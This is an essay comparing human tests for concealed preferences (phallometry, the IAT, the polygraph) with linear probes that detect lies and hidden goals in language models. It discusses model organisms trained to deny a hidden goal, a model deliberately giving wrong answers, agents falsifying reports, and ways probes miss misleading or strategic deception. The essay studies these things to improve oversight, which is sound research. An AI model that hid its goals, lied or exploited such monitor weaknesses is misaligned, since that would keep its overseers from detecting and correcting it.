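# What tests for concealed preferences in people teach about probing AI models for hidden goals

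## How the tests and the probes work

Indirect tests of concealed dispositions are ways to find out what someone prefers, believes or intends without relying on what they say about it. A disposition here is a lasting tendency that shows in behavior only under some conditions. For about seventy years, psychologists have looked for such tendencies by measuring erections, reaction times, sweating and brain activity. AI researchers now look for them in language models by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers a model computes while processing text. They use the probe to judge whether the model is lying or has a hidden goal.

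Asking people or AI models directly about what they may be hiding may not work. Men who are sexually attracted to children may play it down or deny it, especially when an admission could lead to prosecution, as *Validation of the Revised Screening Scale for Pedophilic Interests (SSPI-2) in Portugal* points out. Some people could not answer truthfully even if they tried. The *Frequently Asked Questions* of Project Implicit, a website that offers tests of bias, describe associations that people are "unwilling or unable to report". In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared two model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. Both models deny having a certain hidden goal, but only one of them has it. Because they give the same denial, its text can't show which model is lying.

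### Penile plethysmography

Penile plethysmography (PPG), also called phallometry, records changes in the size of a man's penis while he sees or hears different kinds of material. The Czech psychiatrist Kurt Freund developed the modern method in the 1950s. It rests on the assumption that the man prefers the kind of material that produces the largest response.

Laboratories use one of two gauges, both described by Wilson and Miner (2016) in *Measurement of Male Sexual Arousal and Interest Using Penile Plethysmography*. The volume gauge is a sealed cylinder around the penis that measures swelling through changes in air pressure. The circumference gauge is a ring of thin tubing filled with liquid metal, which changes an electrical signal when it stretches. The volume gauge detects much smaller responses. In the first seconds of arousal, the penis gains volume while its circumference shrinks,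 so one gauge can show a small increase while the other shows a decrease. Most laboratories still use the circumference gauge. It is simpler, and the man can put it on himself, as Bickle, Cameron and colleagues (2021) note in *International overview of phallometric testing for sexual offending behaviour and sexual risk*.

Ward, Thompson and Thornton (2026) describe a test session in full in *Sexual Interest and Arousal in Males Who Are Civilly Committed*. They studied 146 men in a Minnesota civil commitment programme, under which a court can confine someone after his prison term because he seems likely to offend again. Each man first sees a neutral segment, which sets his baseline. He then goes through 21 test segments, each combining pictures with a 90-second recorded narrative about a person of a given sex and stage of maturity. After each segment, the pictures and sound stop for at least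 25 seconds so that his response can subside. Occasionally a star appears or a tone sounds, and he has to press a button so that staff can measure his attention.

The staff then check whether the responses are large enough to score. The Minnesota rule requires at least one increase of 0.47 cm over baseline in the 16 core segments. Men who fail such rules are called non-responders, and *Are There Any Biomarkers for Pedophilia and Sexual Child Abuse?* puts their share at probably 20–25% of those tested.

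For the rest, the software converts responses to z-scores. A z-score is the distance of a response from an average, counted in standard deviations, and in phallometry the average is commonly the man's own. Suppose his responses average 6 mm with a standard deviation of 4 mm. If he averages 8 mm for adult material, his z-score there is +0.5; if he averages 5 mm for child material, it is −0.25. The difference score is

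*difference = mean z for adult material − mean z for child material*,

which here comes to 0.75. Ward and colleagues' version feeds both the peak of each response and the area under its curve into these means. A score of 0.30 or more puts a man in the "adult arousal" group, −0.30 or less puts him in the "child arousal" group, and anything between counts as undifferentiated. Commitment programmes across the United States use similar cut-offs.

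The conversion removes absolute size, which is why the minimum response matters so much. A man with responses one-tenth as large, 0.8 mm and 0.5 mm around an average of 0.6 mm, would also score 0.75, though most of that could be noise.

Other laboratories do nearly every step differently. *The Association Between Previous Suicide Attempts and Risk Level* (Monaghan, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) used records from a Canadian clinic that uses a volume gauge, runs 28 trials and requires a response of at least one cubic centimetre. The clinic discards a test if the man responds most to landscapes. Its index is the highest z-score for child material minus the highest for adult material, so a positive score indicates a stronger response to child material, as a negative score does in Minnesota. *An Efficient Measure of Sexual Interest in Children* pooled scores from several Canadian laboratories and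 divided them at zero, with no middle group. A man with a slight lean towards adult material, say 0.1, would show an adult preference under this rule but be "undifferentiated" under the rule with a middle group.

### The Implicit Association Test

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) uses differences in reaction time to estimate the strength of mental associations. It has two target categories, such as flowers and insects, and two attribute categories, such as pleasant and unpleasant. Words or pictures from all four categories appear one at a time, and the person sorts each with a left or right key as fast as possible. Sorting should be faster when a target and an attribute that the person associates with each other share a key.

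Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, set out the standard version, which has seven blocks and about 190 trials:

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | flowers | insects |
| 2 | 20 | pleasant | unpleasant |
| 3 and 4 | 20 + 40 | flowers or pleasant | insects or unpleasant |
| 5 | 30 | insects | flowers |
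| 6 and 7 | 20 + 40 | insects or pleasant | flowers or unpleasant |

Half the people usually meet the two pairings in the opposite order. The score, called D, compares blocks 3 and 4 with blocks 6 and 7:

*D = (mean time with one pairing − mean time with the other) ÷ standard deviation of the person's times*.

If someone averages 850 milliseconds when insects share a key with pleasant words and 700 when flowers do, with a standard deviation of 300, their D is 150/300, or 0.5. The program calculates one such ratio for blocks 3 and 6 and another for blocks 4 and 7, then averages them. It drops any response slower than ten seconds, and excludes anyone who gave more than a tenth of their responses in under 300 milliseconds, since nobody reads and sorts that fast.

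D runs from −2 to 2. *The importance of disability representation to address implicit bias in the workplace* (Derbyshire, Spencer and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual labels as slight above 0.15, moderate above 0.35 and strong above 0.65. These labels come from a statistical convention. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003) explain in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* that the words on their website matched the customary thresholds for small, medium and large effects. Nobody derived them from how people with a D of 0.65 behave. Researchers also disagree about whether a score of zero means no preference. One group of critics argued that the point of no racial preference lies about half a standard deviation above zero, which would mean that the test counts too many people as biased. The 2021 review defends zero with data from 36 studies.

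### Viewing time, the polygraph and brain measures

In a viewing-time test, people rate pictures for attractiveness and are not told that software is timing each rating. The Affinity test, which Ward and colleagues also gave to their 146 men, uses 80 pictures of clothed people in eight categories of age and sex. It ranks each person's 80 rating times and averages the ranks for each category, so that someone who is slow on every picture does not appear interested in every category.

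The polygraph records breathing, heart rate, relative blood pressure and sweating during questioning. According to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an evidence review for the US government, examiners commonly compare the responses to different questions, score each comparison from +3 to −3 on each measure, and add up the scores. Totals beyond a cutoff at either end count as deceptive or truthful, and those in between count as inconclusive.

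The concealed information test uses much of the same equipment to check whether a person recognizes a fact. The examiner names several versions of a detail that only the culprit should know, such as five possible weapons, and checks whether the true one draws the largest reaction. An innocent person has a 1 in 5 chance of reacting most to the true item on one such question, and a 1 in 3,125 chance of doing so on five in a row.

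In lie detection by brain imaging, people usually answer some questions truthfully and others falsely while a scanner tracks blood oxygen in the brain, a stand-in for neural activity. Researchers then look for regions that are more active during the lies, or train a classifier to tell the two sets of scans apart. Of the tests used on people, such a classifier is the most similar to a probe.

### Linear probes

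A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every token, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces probing back to a diagnostic technique for finding out what information can be read from each part of a network. People started using probes as safety alarms later.

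The common kind is the linear probe. To build one, researchers collect two sets of contrasting examples, such as lies and honest answers, and run the model on all of them. At one layer and at chosen tokens they record the activations, *x*. They then fit a list of weights, *w*, with one weight for each number in *x*, and a constant, *b*, so that the score

*s = w·x + b*

comes out high for the lies and low for the honest answers. The expression *w·x* means: multiply each activation by its weight and add everything up. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of activations, and the score says how far along it an example lies. The usual fitting method, logistic regression, also squeezes *s* into a number between 0 and 1.

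Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Imagine a model with only two activations. Four honest answers give the points (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2), and four lies give (4, 2), (5, 2), (4, 3) and (5, 3). The simplest fit, which *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) calls a mass-mean probe, takes the average lie minus the average honest answer:

*w* = (4.5, 2.5) − (1.5, 1.5) = (3, 1).

The point halfway between the two averages is (3, 2), where *w·x* is 11, so setting *b* = −11 makes the score there zero. The honest answers now score between −7 and −3, and the lies between 3 and 7. A new answer at (3, 3) scores 9 + 3 − 11 = 1, which is on the lying side of zero.

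The researchers must separately decide what score should set off an alarm. Suppose they run the probe on 1,000 ordinary answers and ten of them score above 2.5. A threshold of 2.5 then gives a false alarm on 1% of ordinary text, and the new answer, with its score of 1, doesn't set off an alarm. Hollinsworth and colleagues plot a threshold with this 1% false-alarm rate. Other developers use the middle of the scale. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes while a model is in use, demonstrates a probe with a threshold of 0.5. A friendly message about a recipe scored 0.025, an insult scored 0.991, and the software stopped the model's reply to the insult after a single token.

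A strict threshold requires many harmless examples. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) calculates that at least 59 independent examples are needed to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5%. If the threshold is the highest of *n* harmless scores, the chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 5% is 0.95 to the power *n*, which first drops below 0.05 at *n* = 59. At the same confidence level, a 1% limit requires 299 examples. These calculations cover only false alarms, so they don't show whether the probe will detect hidden goals.

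The PPG score can be written in the same form, where *x* is the pair (mean z for adult material, mean z for child material) and *w* is (1, −1). Freund's successors chose those weights in advance, based on an idea about what arousal means. A probe's weights are computed from its training examples, so they depend on how the two sets of examples differ. If the lies in the toy example had also been longer than the honest answers, the direction (3, 1) might partly measure length.

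Researchers therefore put much of their effort into the examples, but they disagree on which to use. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares several common recipes. One trains on simple true and false statements and reads the activations at the last token of each. Another reads them at every token of a factual response except the final five. A third asks the model about its own previous answer and reads them at the token where it replies. When a recipe uses many tokens, researchers may score each token separately or first pool the activations into a single list, as most of the probes in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) do.

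Hollinsworth and colleagues carefully constructed a training set of 163,016 transcripts. They made about three-quarters of these by adding a follow-up question, such as whether the model answered accurately, to an existing conversation. The added reply can be yes or no and the earlier answer can be honest or deceptive, in all four combinations, so neither the word "yes" nor an earlier lie is enough to identify the label. The set has equal numbers of lies and honest replies, and the team controlled for length. The probes target what the team calls knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false, which is a narrower category than deception. In most training examples, the team infers the model's belief from a fact in the transcript that the reply contradicts. Besides linear probes, they trained larger ones, including a small neural network that takes input from many tokens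 and six layers at once.

For a single fixed model, a probe can't add information to the transcript, though it can take less computation and be more convenient than a careful reading. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* includes a short proof that activations computed from the observable text contain no information beyond that text, since anyone with the model and unlimited computing power could recompute them. But with the two models that give the same denial, the text doesn't show which model wrote it, and the activations can differ, so a probe may add information.

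### Reliability, validity and error rates

**Reliability** is how closely a measurement's results agree when it is repeated. The 2021 review by Greenwald and colleagues reports an average correlation of 0.50 between two sittings of the same IAT (1 is perfect agreement). Parts of a single sitting agree better, at 0.80. The review considers 0.50 high enough for comparing groups but too low for judging an individual from one test.

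A probe looks far more repeatable than the IAT, because the same activations always give the same score. Rounding can change the activations slightly when a computer processes texts in different batches, but *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that this flips fewer than one verdict in a thousand when the probe reads the prompt. Once the model is writing, the same rounding can change which word it picks, and the probe then scores a different text. Rerunning a probe is also a much easier test than retesting a person on the IAT, because a person's mood, memory and attention can change between sessions.

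**Criterion validity** is how well a score agrees with an independent outcome or classification. Measuring it requires a criterion that everyone accepts, and the National Research Council found cases where there wasn't one. Of the first 2,000 people tested in a US Department of Energy security programme, 85 showed significant reactions, and all 85 were cleared after admitting minor infractions. If the test was meant to detect spies, these were all false alarms, but the department's examiners seemed to count such admissions as successes.

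When there is a criterion, two rates describe a test's accuracy. **Sensitivity** is the share of true cases it flags, and **specificity** is the share of non-cases it clears. In Ward and colleagues' data, with a diagnosis of pedophilic disorder as the criterion, the child-arousal group included 44 of the 71 men with the diagnosis, a sensitivity of 62%, and excluded 57 of the 75 men without it, a specificity of 76%. These figures may overstate the test's accuracy, because 45% of the men had more than one PPG on record and the clinicians may have used earlier results in their diagnoses.

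Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the undifferentiated men also count as positive, the same test on the same men has a higher sensitivity of 86% (61 of 71) and a lower specificity of 47% (35 of 75). The National Research Council calls such thresholds policy choices, and adds that people in polygraph programmes showed little awareness that they were making such choices.

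**Balanced accuracy** is the average of sensitivity and specificity at a chosen threshold. It is 69% for the narrower PPG rule and 66% for the wider one. A test can't get a high balanced accuracy just by clearing everybody. In a group of 10,000 employees with ten spies, a test that did so would be right 99.9% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

**AUROC** needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random non-case, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is 0.73 when each of the 71 diagnosed men is compared with each of the 75 others, using only the three PPG groups to rank them.

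A high AUROC can hide a weak alarm. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports reached 0.979 on transcripts of AI agents at work. With the threshold set for false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts; at 1% it caught 18.9%. An AUROC averages over every possible threshold, and a monitor that must rarely disturb anyone uses only the strict end. (The agents were Gemini models, and the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed their transcripts. So whatever the probe picked up, it was not the inner state of the agent that had lied.)

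How often an alarm is correct also depends on the **base rate**, meaning how common true cases are among those tested. The National Research Council imagines a polygraph with an AUROC of 0.90, set to catch 80% of liars. Among 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, it flags 4,800 people, of whom 4,000 are guilty. Among 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, it flags about 1,606 people, of whom eight are spies. The same arithmetic applies to probes. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a million honest messages produce 10,000 alarms.

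**Construct validity** is how well theory and evidence support the claim that a score measures what it is named after. No single number measures it, but some numbers are relevant. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji took a higher correlation with self-reports as a sign that a scoring method captured associations better. Under the old scoring, those correlations ran from 0.11 for attitudes to age to 0.69 for the candidates in the 2000 US election. For the polygraph, the National Research Council describes the theory as a chain in which lying causes psychological arousal, arousal causes bodily changes, and the machine records them. The first two links are weak because fear of a false accusation also causes arousal, and people differ in how their bodies show it. A linear probe for lies also depends on a chain of three links. The model has to represent somewhere that its statement is false, that representation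 has to point in much the same direction across kinds of lie, and the training examples have to isolate it from other things that accompany lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite work that puts the second link in doubt, because different forms of deception may have different representations or be spread across many directions.

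## From a signal to a preference, a belief or a goal

An examiner who uses a PPG score to predict a man's behavior makes four inferences: that the change in penis size reflects sexual arousal, that the arousal reflects interest in the kind of person shown, that this interest is stronger than his interest in adults (which would make it a preference), and that the preference affects what he does. If each inference were right nine times in ten, and the errors were independent, all four would be right about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

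Each of these steps can fail. Erections can happen without sexual arousal, most obviously during sleep, and men who barely respond in the laboratory presumably have preferences too. A man who is aroused may be reacting to an event in the recorded story rather than to the age of the person in it, or may still be aroused from the previous segment. The step from interest to preference depends on the difference score, which can be the same for a man with a strong interest in both adults and children as for a man with a faint interest in both. Some people with a sexual preference for children never act on it, and some men who abuse children prefer adults.

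### Accuracy and explanation

A test might classify people well even if nobody could defend these steps. The National Research Council accepted that a set of bodily measures could be accurate enough to be useful in certain settings without strong support for the theory behind it. But accuracy figures describe only the people and conditions in the trials. To trust a test in untried settings, the Council also wanted construct validity, with evidence for every step.

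Its example was an airport X-ray machine. Suppose the machine finds every weapon in a series of trials, but nobody disguised one. Its accuracy would look impressive but would be little evidence that it can find disguised weapons. Someone who knows how different materials show up in an X-ray image can work out which disguises would succeed, including untried ones. Developers want to use probes on models whose goals they don't know, and trials of the probes never include such models.

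The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). For attributes with no single outcome that is an acceptable criterion, they proposed writing down a network of predictions that connect the attribute to things people can observe, and then checking them. If PPG measures a lasting preference, for example, scores should be fairly stable over the years and should agree with other measures of the same preference. When a prediction fails, the test may be bad, but the theory may also be wrong or the experiment badly designed, so a single result rarely settles whether the test is valid.

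The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack described a related problem in *Can Cognitive Processes Be Inferred from Neuroimaging Data?* (2006). After experiments show that a mental process activates a brain region, researchers often infer the process from activity in the region. This inference is valid only if few other processes activate the region. Poldrack used a database of imaging studies to check this for language and Broca's area, a region known for its role in speech. Activity there raised the probability that a task involved language from an assumed 50% to only 69%. Likewise, training shows that lies produce high scores on a probe, but a high score is good evidence of a lie only if little else produces one.

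### The dispute over the IAT

Psychologists have argued for more than twenty years about what the IAT measures. Many of them described it as a way to reach attitudes that people can't or won't report. In *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, Schimmack (2021) criticizes the test's developers for retreating to the claim that it measures the strength of associations. He compares this to saying that a thermometer measures the expansion of mercury, which is true but doesn't show that the thermometer measures temperature.

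His main argument uses a second reaction-time test, evaluative priming, which measures whether briefly seeing an image or word makes people faster to judge something as good or bad. If both tests measure a hidden attitude that differs from the stated one, they should agree with each other better than either agrees with self-ratings. But the IAT correlates less with priming than with self-ratings (0.24 versus 0.31 for race, and 0.38 versus 0.63 for politics). Schimmack concludes that the IAT is a noisy measure of the same attitudes that a questionnaire measures more cheaply. He uses an estimate that only 20% of the variation in race IAT scores is valid. The philosopher Edouard Machery was similarly pessimistic in *Anomalies in Implicit Attitudes Research* (2021), which found unresolved problems with the validity, reliability and predictive power of indirect measures, and with the claim that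 implicit attitudes cause behavior.

Kurdi, Ratliff and Cunningham (2021) reply in *Can the Implicit Association Test Serve as a Valid Measure of Automatic Cognition?* by defending the IAT as a measure of thought that occurs without intention or control. On this view, the test may measure much the same attitude as a questionnaire, but when people have less control over their answers. This position is reasonable, but it gives up the idea of a separate hidden attitude.

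Vianello and Bar-Anan (2021), who had collected the data Schimmack used, reanalyzed it in *Can the Implicit Association Test Measure Automatic Judgment?* They made different assumptions about how the measures relate and reached different conclusions. When Schimmack reran their model, it gave implicit attitudes a weight of 0.66 for past voting and stated attitudes a weight of 0.10. His own model gives 0.11 and 0.71, respectively. The two kinds of political attitude correlate at about 0.9, so the data contain little information about how much each contributes, and the weights depend on the modelling assumptions.

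I think the underlying trouble is that nobody fixed in advance how closely the IAT should agree with self-reports.

Defenders of the test have taken higher correlations with self-reports as a sign of better scoring, and low ones as a sign that the test detects something people don't report. These correlations can't support the test if both high and low values count in its favor. The same ambiguity arises when a probe's result conflicts with a model's answer, because the probe may have detected a concealed belief or may be wrong.

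### Whether probes find beliefs

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested whether probes that seem to detect belief actually do. They used Meta's LLaMA 30b to rebuild a well-known probe that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on true and false statements. At one late layer, the probe classified 81% of scientific statements correctly, although its training statements were about other subjects. When the researchers negated the scientific statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37%, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 19%, so this one seems to have partly ignored it. Training on the original scientific statements, plus 550 negated statements about companies, raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 60%.

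Better training data can fix negation, but the researchers argue that a deeper problem would remain. People can only label statements they know to be true or false, so the training set consists of settled facts. For these, "true" coincides with "commonly believed", "easy to verify online" and "accepted by scientists". A probe that detected one of these properties instead of truth would do just as well in testing, but it would go wrong on disputed questions, where people would most like to know what the model believes.

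Another method, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids labels. It gives the probe pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, and trains it to minimize

*loss = (1 − p₁ − p₂)² + min(p₁, p₂)²*,

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the probabilities of truth that it assigns to the two. The first term makes them add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards zero. But a probe can do this without any information about truth. If it gives 0.97 to every sentence without a "not" and 0.03 to every sentence with one, its loss is only 0.0009. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes found almost exactly this solution at two of the three layers they reported, and their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. Checking more rules of logic would exclude some wrong answers, but "true and commonly believed" obeys the rule about adding up to 1 just as well as "true" does.

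Even an accurate probe may not detect what the model itself believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who predicts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his answer. The predictions are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them or invest based on them.

Herrmann and Levinstein later turned these objections into four requirements in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). A belief-like representation should be accurate on questions the model should be able to answer. It should be coherent, so that rewording a sentence doesn't change the result. It should be uniform across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. All four are matters of degree. The evidence on uniformity was somewhat discouraging, because Marks and Tegmark had found that the direction for truth could differ even between positive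 and negative statements about cities.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs. They reject the argument by some critics that a system trained only to predict the next word can't have any, because they think these critics confuse what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans still came to track the truth about many things because it helped them reproduce. Whether language models also track the truth is a question for experiments.

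Goals are harder to probe for than beliefs. An encyclopedia can supply labels for true and false statements, but no similar source exists for a model's goals. A goal also may not be stored in one place. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (Angelou and Smith, 2025) gives the example of a chess program that searches through possible moves. It makes sense to say that the program knows one move is better than another, but that knowledge comes from the whole search rather than from any single variable. If a model's goal works like this, a probe at one layer could miss it even with perfect training data.

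### The shortage of agreed examples

To measure a deception detector's accuracy, researchers need cases in which a model is definitely deceiving someone. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't have any good enough cases. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

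Much deceptive behavior doesn't meet this standard. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then play in the garden. It may be planning to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. One test is whether it gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice could also have a plan to mislead, but a learned reflex is more likely.

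Instructions and invented scenarios cause further problems because a model may treat them as fiction or come to believe them. In one test, a user told the model Gemma 3 that a correct answer would help build a biological weapon and asked it to answer with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. It probably wasn't trying to deceive the user, since it announced what it was doing, but the usual rule counts its answer as a lie because it gives the right answer in other contexts. Researchers still use rules of this kind. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gets a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right.

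Smith and colleagues considered looking for known falsehoods instead, as Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes do. Researchers then don't have to prove an intention to deceive, but they still have to establish what the model believes. This approach also misses deception by true statements, which Berger (2026) examines in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*. He cites the American case of Samuel Bronston, who was asked under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston truthfully replied that his company had had one for about six months, without mentioning that he had also had personal accounts.

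Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one and a misleading one that wasn't false. Gemma 2 chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama 3.1 chose it 67 times when asked to deceive without lying and shown two examples. Mistral chose it 22 times, which is below chance. Berger then trained probes on about 6,200 other true and false statements, presented either alone or as answers in a short dialogue, and ran them on all the prepared answers. The table shows how many answers of each kind the probes flagged.

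| Model | Training format | False answers | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 | dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral | statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral | dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 | statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 | dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |

Probes trained on plain statements missed about half of the misleading answers. Probes trained on dialogue missed fewer, and Berger suggests that they may partly detect deceptiveness. A simpler possibility is that they reacted to answers that didn't fit the question. For example, one answer to what a hippopotamus eats is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. The test also used prepared text without the instruction to deceive, so no model was trying to mislead anyone during the measurements. Berger also warns that the models'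 choices in the first experiment may have been reflexes or role-play.

The gap he found is real, but follow-up questions could narrow it. If the examiner had asked Bronston whether he personally had ever had an account, he would have had to lie, admit it or refuse to answer. Smith and colleagues suggest questioning models this way and running the detector on their replies.

### A weak hope and a strong hope

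How much these problems matter depends on what the detector is for. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) distinguishes two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among several in an audit. For that, a score that rises with misbehavior in general would be enough, even if it didn't detect lying specifically. The strong hope is that a detector will support confident claims about belief, such as a 95% probability that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal.

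There are arguments for pursuing each. Harmful behavior matters whatever the model believes, and a model could have a bad goal it isn't aware of, which even an honest answer wouldn't reveal. But the most dangerous models may need to know their goal to pursue it consistently across many conversations. Evidence that a model knew what it was doing would also help investigators tell a plan from a one-off mistake.

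The strong hope requires a very low miss rate. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the probe gives false alarms on 1% of models without one. For a clean result to lower the probability of a hidden goal to 5%, the probe must miss no more than about 5% of the models that have one. Nobody can measure the miss rate directly without a collection of models known to be hiding such goals.

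Model organisms are the usual substitute, but using them is circular. To show that an organism is lying, its makers have to show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that some other method can expose. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

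They built 13 models of their own, with more attention to this point. One kind believes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, one of these models used the feminine forms *allée* and *contente*. This is the sort of evidence Cronbach and Meehl had in mind, because the belief affects a task unrelated to the denial. On unfamiliar tasks of this sort, the models of this kind built on the newer of two base models acted on the belief 78% of the time.

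Probes did much worse on these organisms than on models that had merely been told to lie. For the three detectors that don't read the model's written reasoning, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. A language model that did read the reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the team had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is far out of reach but the weak one is still plausible. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) presents another way to read a model's internal state and likewise recommends using it as one signal within an audit.

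### People and models as subjects

Models are easier to test than people in some ways. Researchers can copy a model, start every copy from the same state and ask thousands of versions of the same question, but all the answers come from one subject. Cooney and colleagues trained separate probes for each model, so good results on one model don't validate the probe for another, much as a thousand PPG sessions with one man would reveal little about other men.

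The greatest advantage of working with models is that researchers can change a model's activations and see what happens, which nobody can do with a person's sexual preference. Herrmann and Levinstein describe how such changes could show whether a model uses a supposed belief. If it does, shifting its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false should make it stop recommending an umbrella in the rain. This test is more informative than asking the model whether the sentence is true, because an edit that makes it say "false" might only have changed the word it was about to write.

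In other ways, people are easier to study than models. Economists can find out what someone believes by offering bets, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model can't collect the winnings and may not care about money. Smith and colleagues note that observers can usually assume an animal has a few basic motives, such as hunger and fear, and work out its beliefs from its actions. Observers don't know a model's motives or its beliefs, so many combinations of the two fit the same behavior. If a model only converses, they can also only check its statements against each other. Agents that run software and use tools are better subjects because their actions can contradict their statements.

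It may also be unclear whose beliefs a probe is supposed to find. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* points out that a model can play characters who disagree about what is true, such as a conspiracy theorist, and many existing probes fail when it does. People play parts too, but a psychologist can usually assume that their preferences will be much the same afterwards. Researchers have to show that a belief or goal persists across a model's characters before they can attribute it to the model as a whole.

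## Comparisons of groups assumed to differ

Most evidence for tests of concealed preferences comes from known-group comparisons. Researchers choose one group they expect to have the preference and another they expect to lack it, give both the same test and compare the scores. For tests of sexual interest in children, the first group nearly always consists of men who have committed sexual offences against children. The second may be men who offended against adults, men convicted of non-sexual crimes, or volunteers with no known offences.

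This design doesn't require anyone to admit anything, because courts and prisons supply the labels. But the test is supposed to measure what attracts a man, which a conviction for something he did doesn't establish. *A Meta-Analysis of Viewing Time Measures of Sexual Interest in Children* (Schmidt, Babchishin and Lehmann, 2016) calls offenders a proxy group, meaning one that contains more men with the interest than other groups do, though nobody knows how many more.

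### Phallometric scores of offenders and other men

*Validity in Phallometric Testing for Sexual Interests in Children* (McPhail, Fernane and colleagues, 2017) is the largest summary of PPG studies. It pooled 37 samples with 6,785 participants, comparing men who had offended against children with various controls. Several procedures separated the groups. Tests that used slides, or slides with sound, were more valid than others, and so were tests scored with z-scores.

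The differences between groups ranged from small to large, according to *Are There Any Biomarkers for Pedophilia and Sexual Child Abuse?* Because the range is so wide, an average over dozens of procedures is a poor guide to the one procedure a clinic uses. In *Conceptual and Empirical Issues in Pedohebephilic Interest*, McPhail (2019) calls the lack of a standard procedure a problem for validation.

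One large study, with 1,136 participants, compared men who had offended against children with men who had not offended and found a modest difference. The AUROC was 0.65, meaning that a random offender outscored a random non-offender 65 times in 100. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the two averages are only about 0.55 standard deviations apart and the curves share almost 80% of their area. On that assumption, a cut-off that clears 95% of the non-offenders would flag only about 14% of the offenders. *Are There Any Biomarkers for Pedophilia and Sexual Child Abuse?* adds that better pictures could probably raise the AUROC to as much as 0.85.

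Ray Blanchard and colleagues reported much better figures in 2001 from a Canadian laboratory that used the volume gauge. Bickle and colleagues cite the study's specificity as 96% in telling men who prefer adults from men who prefer children. *Double-blind, Placebo-controlled Trial of Sildenafil in Phallometric Testing* (Kolla, Klassen and colleagues, 2010), a paper from the same laboratory, reports the study's sensitivity. This was measured in men who had been accused of offences against children but said they preferred adult women. Blanchard's team assumed that the men most likely to be hiding a preference were those with at least three child victims outside the family and no charges involving adults. The test classified 36 of these 59 men (61%) as preferring children. With so few men, the true rate could plausibly be between 48% and 72%.

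The test flagged the smallest share among men with a single child victim outside the family, and the share rose with the number of victims. A valid test should show this rise if the number of victims is a rough sign of preference. The rise is better evidence than the 61% itself because it doesn't require assuming that every man in any of the groups has the preference. The number of victims also reflects opportunity and how long a man went undetected, but it is hard to see why those would affect his response to pictures.

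The 61% figure has limited practical use. A man with three unrelated child victims already has a history that suggests a preference for children, so a positive test adds relatively little. The test would be most useful for men with one victim, whose histories are ambiguous, but its sensitivity in that group can't be calculated because nobody knows which of the men have the preference.

The measured specificity also depends on the choice of controls. Freund and Watson (1991), in *Assessment of the Sensitivity and Specificity of a Phallometric Test*, found a specificity of 96.9% when the controls were men who had offended against adult women, but 80.6% when they were paid volunteers. The same test therefore had a false-alarm rate of about 3% with one group and 19% with the other. Men facing an assessment have reasons to control their responses that volunteers lack, and some of the volunteers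 may have had the interest being tested for. We can't tell from this comparison which explanation is right. A clinic that quotes only the 96.9% figure is assuming that its clients resemble the men who had offended against adult women.

### What impure groups do to the figures

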